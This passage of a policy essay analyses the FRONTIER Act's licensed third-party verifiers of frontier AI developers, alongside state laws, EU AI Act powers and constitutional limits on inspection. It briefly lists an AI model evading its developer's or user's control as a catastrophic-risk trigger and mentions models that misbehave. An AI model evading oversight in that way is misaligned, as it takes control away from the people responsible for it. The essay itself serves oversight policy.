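| Very large | Also has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion on AI development | Licensed verifier, reporting at least every six months on whether its safeguards are adequate |

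A developer has to meet both financial tests to reach a higher tier. A company that spent $12 billion on a model for its own use and sold nothing would stay in the lowest tier and need no auditor. The Commerce Department could raise the thresholds but not lower them, so it couldn't close this gap.

The verifier would have a right to "unredacted materials, records, personnel, systems", including those that concern internal use. The company could impose security rules, but only reasonable and narrow ones. The verifier would have to disclose any important limit in its report. This is better access than any evaluator had at OpenAI in 2026, but the bill doesn't require a developer to create usage logs. The Commerce Department could add that duty when it sets minimum standards for safety frameworks. Without it, a verifier could demand only the records the company had decided to keep.

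Verifiers would send each report to the developer and the Commerce Department at the same time, so no executive could soften it first. State attorneys general could also request reports, though the bill guarantees unredacted copies only to federal officials. Commerce could order a new assessment to reproduce a verifier's findings, much as the engineers in Gujarat repeated auditors' readings. These reassessments would work better if the department had to do some at random.

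### How much a verifier could compel

A verifier could recommend changes, and the developer would have 14 days to describe what it would do about them. The bill would not require the developer to follow the recommendations, though the department's rules could in some circumstances. A developer that refused access would face a penalty of up to $1 million a day. Three months of refusal would cost at most about $90 million, a small sum next to the billions these companies spend. The threat of an injunction from the federal or a state attorney general would probably matter more, because executives who defy a court can go to jail.

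If a verifier decided that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend work on the model or its use inside the company. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) explains that a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final order after 90 unless the secretary made a fresh finding. Defying an order could cost $10 million a day, and doing so wilfully would be a crime.

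Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes licensed verifiers, supports the bill but wants the government to have more ways to make companies fix weaknesses early. That seems right, because the FRONTIER Act gives the government few options between a written recommendation and an emergency order. A bank examiner, by contrast, can lower a bank's rating years before the bank is in danger.

The developer would also choose its own verifier, and nothing in the bill's provisions on verifiers prevents it from replacing one whose report it disliked. Fathom and the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, see competition as a strength. Verifiers could improve their methods without waiting for Congress, and the department could revoke the licence of one whose work proved inadequate. But factories in Gujarat also chose their auditors, and they got false readings. A verifier could lose a client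 immediately, but might not lose its licence until a model it had approved turned out to be dangerous. The department should at least have to approve any change of verifier.

Verifiers would be immune from almost all lawsuits over disasters they failed to prevent. Victims could sue only over death or serious injury, and only with clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct. Without some protection, few small organisations would take a job in which one mistake could bankrupt them. But a careless verifier would risk little more than losing its licence.

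### Would the bill reach a chief executive?

Suppose the chief executive from the earlier example uses a private copy of a model to plan an unlawful seizure of power. The bill is about "catastrophic risk", which means a risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of several things:

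- helping somebody make or release a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, with assistance that is not publicly available
- carrying out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

The executive's project would probably fall outside all of these, because the model is not building a weapon and the executive misusing it still controls it and supervises it closely. The project would qualify more easily if the executive used the model to write a cyber weapon capable of enough damage.

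This affects the verifier's access as well as penalties. The verifier would be entitled to whatever is "reasonably necessary" for assessing catastrophic risk, so the company's lawyers could argue that the executive's sessions were irrelevant. The bill also requires the developer to report unauthorised access to a model as an incident, but a chief executive may be the person who authorises access.

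Congress could largely fix this by adding to the list cases where a developer's leaders use a model to gain power unlawfully, without applying the thresholds for deaths and damage. It would then need to let verifiers examine who had used each model, even if they suspected no one.

### The bill's progress

The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees on 23 July, according to LegiScan's history of the bill (*FRONTIER Act*, 2026). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that the bill's Republican author, Jay Obernolte, hoped for a hearing in November and thought a floor vote in December was possible. OpenAI endorsed parts of the bill in September. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported that this was the first time the company had supported a federal requirement for third-party assessment.

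In November Democrats won both houses of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Lori Trahan, the bill's Democratic author, was rewriting it and might go ahead without Obernolte. Her version would add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement. Unpassed bills lapse when the new Congress begins in January, so she would have to reintroduce the bill.

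Her party will not control the White House, and the law firm Crowell & Moring calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain in its forecast, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Nat Purser, whose institute campaigns for compulsory audits, told the Associated Press that she sees "real dealmaking potential" because the public is more engaged and states are passing their own laws.

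A rival bill from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a dangerous system. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers only systems offered to third parties and excludes incidents during structured testing. It would therefore not cover an executive's private model, or an attack like the one on Hugging Face, which began in an internal test of an unreleased model.

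### State laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents and send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use of their models. The law creates no inspector, so officials depend on what companies disclose.

The law's whistleblower rules would be more useful against a company's leaders. A large developer must let staff report dangers anonymously, and must share these reports with its officers and directors every quarter. It does not have to show a report to an officer or director accused in it. Banks follow a similar rule for suspicious transactions by their own directors. Such a rule would have helped an employee like Wilkinson at Danske Bank only if a director who was not implicated had been willing to act.

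New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties to publish safety plans and report incidents. It also creates an office for large AI developers inside the state's financial regulator, which made the payments firm Block hire a monitor. The regulator already supervises banks, so its staff know how to question executives and follow up on findings, but the law does not station them at the developers. Illinois has a comparable frontier-safety law, SB 315.

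California has also considered private verifiers through SB 813, which, as introduced in 2025, would have let the state approve private organisations to certify developers and given certified companies some protection in lawsuits. Developers could have ignored the scheme, so it is a weak tool against a company with something to hide. Another California bill, AB 1405, would create a register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. This would help customers identify bad auditors but would not give good ones access to developers. In the autumn of 2026, Leicht wrote that California had just joined a few other states in adopting the verifier approach.

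State laws are especially useful when the suspected executive is on good terms with the president, because the president cannot dismiss a state attorney general. But the original FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new transparency, audit or incident-reporting duties on AI developers. Trahan's office named the laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets of this clause. On 19 November she proposed to override only weaker state laws and leave stricter ones in force.

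The White House can also pressure a state directly. In February 2026 it told the leader of Utah's senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill on safety plans and incident reports, and the senate then let the bill die, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). A Republican had written the bill, and a state House committee had passed it without dissent. A state might not easily be able to impose an inspector if Washington objected.

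### The European Union's powers

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission powers over the most capable general-purpose models that no American agency has. The Commission can demand documents from a developer. If these are not enough, or if a panel of scientists warns of a serious risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can ask for access through an API or other technical means, including source code. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also require a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw a model from the European market.

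These powers took effect in August 2026 and are the closest thing that exists to a right to look inside a frontier developer. They let officials evaluate a model when there is a reason, but would not place anyone permanently at the company or provide a list of who had used which model. The Act mainly covers models that a company places on the European market, and its preamble excludes some models used purely for internal processes, so it might never cover a chief executive's private copy in California. European officials would also find it hard to inspect an American company's servers if the American government objected.

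### Agreement and pressure

September's White House accord on auditors is voluntary, and the Associated Press reports that Trump has encouraged "self-policing". The accord may have sped up OpenAI's November agreements with its four assessors. But it gives assessors no right to stay, and a signatory that dismissed one would break its promise without breaking the law.

Leicht would build on this kind of informal pressure. He expects Congress to be too slow, so he suggests that the White House simply tell developers it wants evaluators permanently inside their companies. The evaluators would sit in company Slack channels, read logs and ask to speak to executives. If something went wrong, an official would call the chief executive and ask the company to let the evaluators investigate. Companies preparing to go public would be unlikely to sue. The government could formalise the arrangement later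 through agreements with the evaluators, contracts with developers or an industry body that sets its own standards.

He doubts that governing by telephone is quite constitutional and calls it "an objectionable state of affairs", but thinks it may be the only option available in time. As an emergency measure for models that misbehave, it is probably better than waiting. It protects poorly against a chief executive who is a friend of the president, because nobody would make the call. It would also give people who depend on one administration's goodwill access to the most sensitive records of several companies.

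### Private verifiers or public supervisors

Kevin Werbach and Peter Conti-Brown, of the University of Pennsylvania, and the legal scholar Peter Wills have argued for public supervisors of AI developers, and Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, has backed the idea in Congress. Bank supervision lends the argument some support. A bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners, and their access does not depend on a listed type of catastrophe. Thrifts also took more risks after their examiners left.

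Leicht prefers private evaluators because he thinks few officials have the necessary expertise, while organisations such as METR already know the developers' staff and can work with whichever department ends up in charge of AI. He also thinks it too intrusive for government officials to sit inside private companies, and compares this to party officials in Chinese firms. That worry is reasonable, but an evaluator acting at a White House official's request would hardly be separate from the government either.

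A combination might keep most of the advantages. With money from a levy on developers, a public agency could assign, pay and check private teams, much as the Gujarat reform did with auditors. The agency would hold the legal right of access, so a developer would gain nothing by replacing a team. The weak point would be that a president can replace the agency's leaders. Sending the teams' reports directly to Congress and the states as well would reduce that risk.

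### The case against a mandate

Opponents of new rules argue that the rules cost too much. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimates that replacing state AI laws with one federal standard would save the government about $600 billion by 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, a figure that rests on the group's own assumptions. The estimate also covers state AI laws of every kind and has little to do with the cost of placing overseers at a handful of companies.

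A developer that only just reached the FRONTIER Act's top tier would spend about $3.3 billion a year on AI. If a verifier's team had 30 people at $500,000 each, it would cost $15 million, or roughly 0.5% of that. The developer's staff time spent answering questions might cost as much again. Delaying a release could cost far more, but the bill wouldn't let a verifier do that on its own authority.

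The shortage of people and methods is a stronger objection. In a mark-up of a proposed federal framework for AI, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that the framework relies on evaluation methods and certified assessors that "do not yet exist". Developing the methods and training the assessors would take years, and a law can't create them by requiring their use. If every developer needed a certified assessor next year, the government would either certify weak assessors or let companies miss the deadline.

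The FRONTIER Act would require the biggest developers to hire a verifier within a year of the first licence being granted to a verifier with room for clients. This avoids an impossible deadline, but a commerce secretary who disliked the law could delay it indefinitely by licensing nobody. Setting a fixed date on which government staff would take over the work if no verifier had a licence would remove the incentive to withhold licences.

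Critics also fear that rules protect established companies from newcomers. The bill's sponsors answer that it spares start-ups. Representative Scott Franklin, in a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, says it is aimed at "the handful of companies developing the most powerful frontier AI models". Given the spending thresholds, that answer is fairly convincing with regard to developers. The risk to newcomers may be greater among verifiers, where a licence could favour the few organisations that already have access. Under the bill, the Government Accountability Office would report each year on barriers to entering that market and on verifiers' independence.

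### Inspections without a warrant

The Constitution's ban on unreasonable searches protects businesses as well as homes. In 1978 the Supreme Court held that federal workplace safety inspectors need a warrant if an employer refuses to let them in. Industries with a long history of close regulation, such as alcohol, guns and mining, are an exception. The Court interpreted this exception narrowly in a 2015 case about hotel guest registers, and held that a business must normally have a chance to ask a neutral judge to review a demand before it is penalized for refusing.

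AI development has no such history, so a law that let inspectors open a developer's logs at will, with immediate punishment for refusal, would be vulnerable to challenge. Hiring private verifiers might not avoid the problem, since in 1989 the Court treated drug tests by private railways as government searches because federal rules had required or encouraged them. The FRONTIER Act has some protection against such a challenge because the government would have to go to court to collect a penalty or get an injunction, but a developer could object that daily penalties mount while it waits for a ruling.

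The warrant requirement is less of an obstacle than it sounds. Inspectors can get a warrant without evidence of an offence if they show that they chose the company under a neutral inspection plan, and a judge can issue it without warning the company. A law on AI developers could expressly authorise such warrants and require developers to preserve their logs during any dispute over access.

### Private bodies with public power

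Courts are wary of laws that give a private organisation power over others. In 2022 a federal appeals court struck down a law that let a private authority write national rules for horse racing with little government control, and Congress responded by giving the Federal Trade Commission more power over the rules. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a telephone subsidy scheme in which a private company does much of the calculation, because a public agency makes the final decision.

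The FRONTIER Act's verifiers look safe by this standard because they would judge and recommend, and the commerce secretary would decide whether to restrict a model. A bill that let verifiers themselves forbid a release would be much riskier. Lawmakers who want a stronger overseer would therefore have to give the extra power to an official, whom the president could probably dismiss. A private verifier would be harder to remove directly, though the president could press the Commerce Department to find grounds for revoking its licence.

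### Trade secrets

A developer might also claim that an overseer takes its property. In a 1984 case about a pesticide maker's secret data, the Supreme Court held that disclosing a trade secret after promising to keep it confidential can be a taking of property, for which the government must pay. A developer would have a much weaker claim if an inspector saw its secrets but kept them confidential, and regulators of medicines and chemicals have seen companies' secrets for decades.

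The FRONTIER Act would exempt verifiers' reports from freedom-of-information requests and let developers remove trade secrets from the public versions. Federal or state officials could challenge an excessive redaction, and the Commerce Department would then have 30 days to review it. These protections should be enough to defeat most property claims, but the public would depend on officials to notice when a company had hidden information about its leaders by calling it a trade secret.
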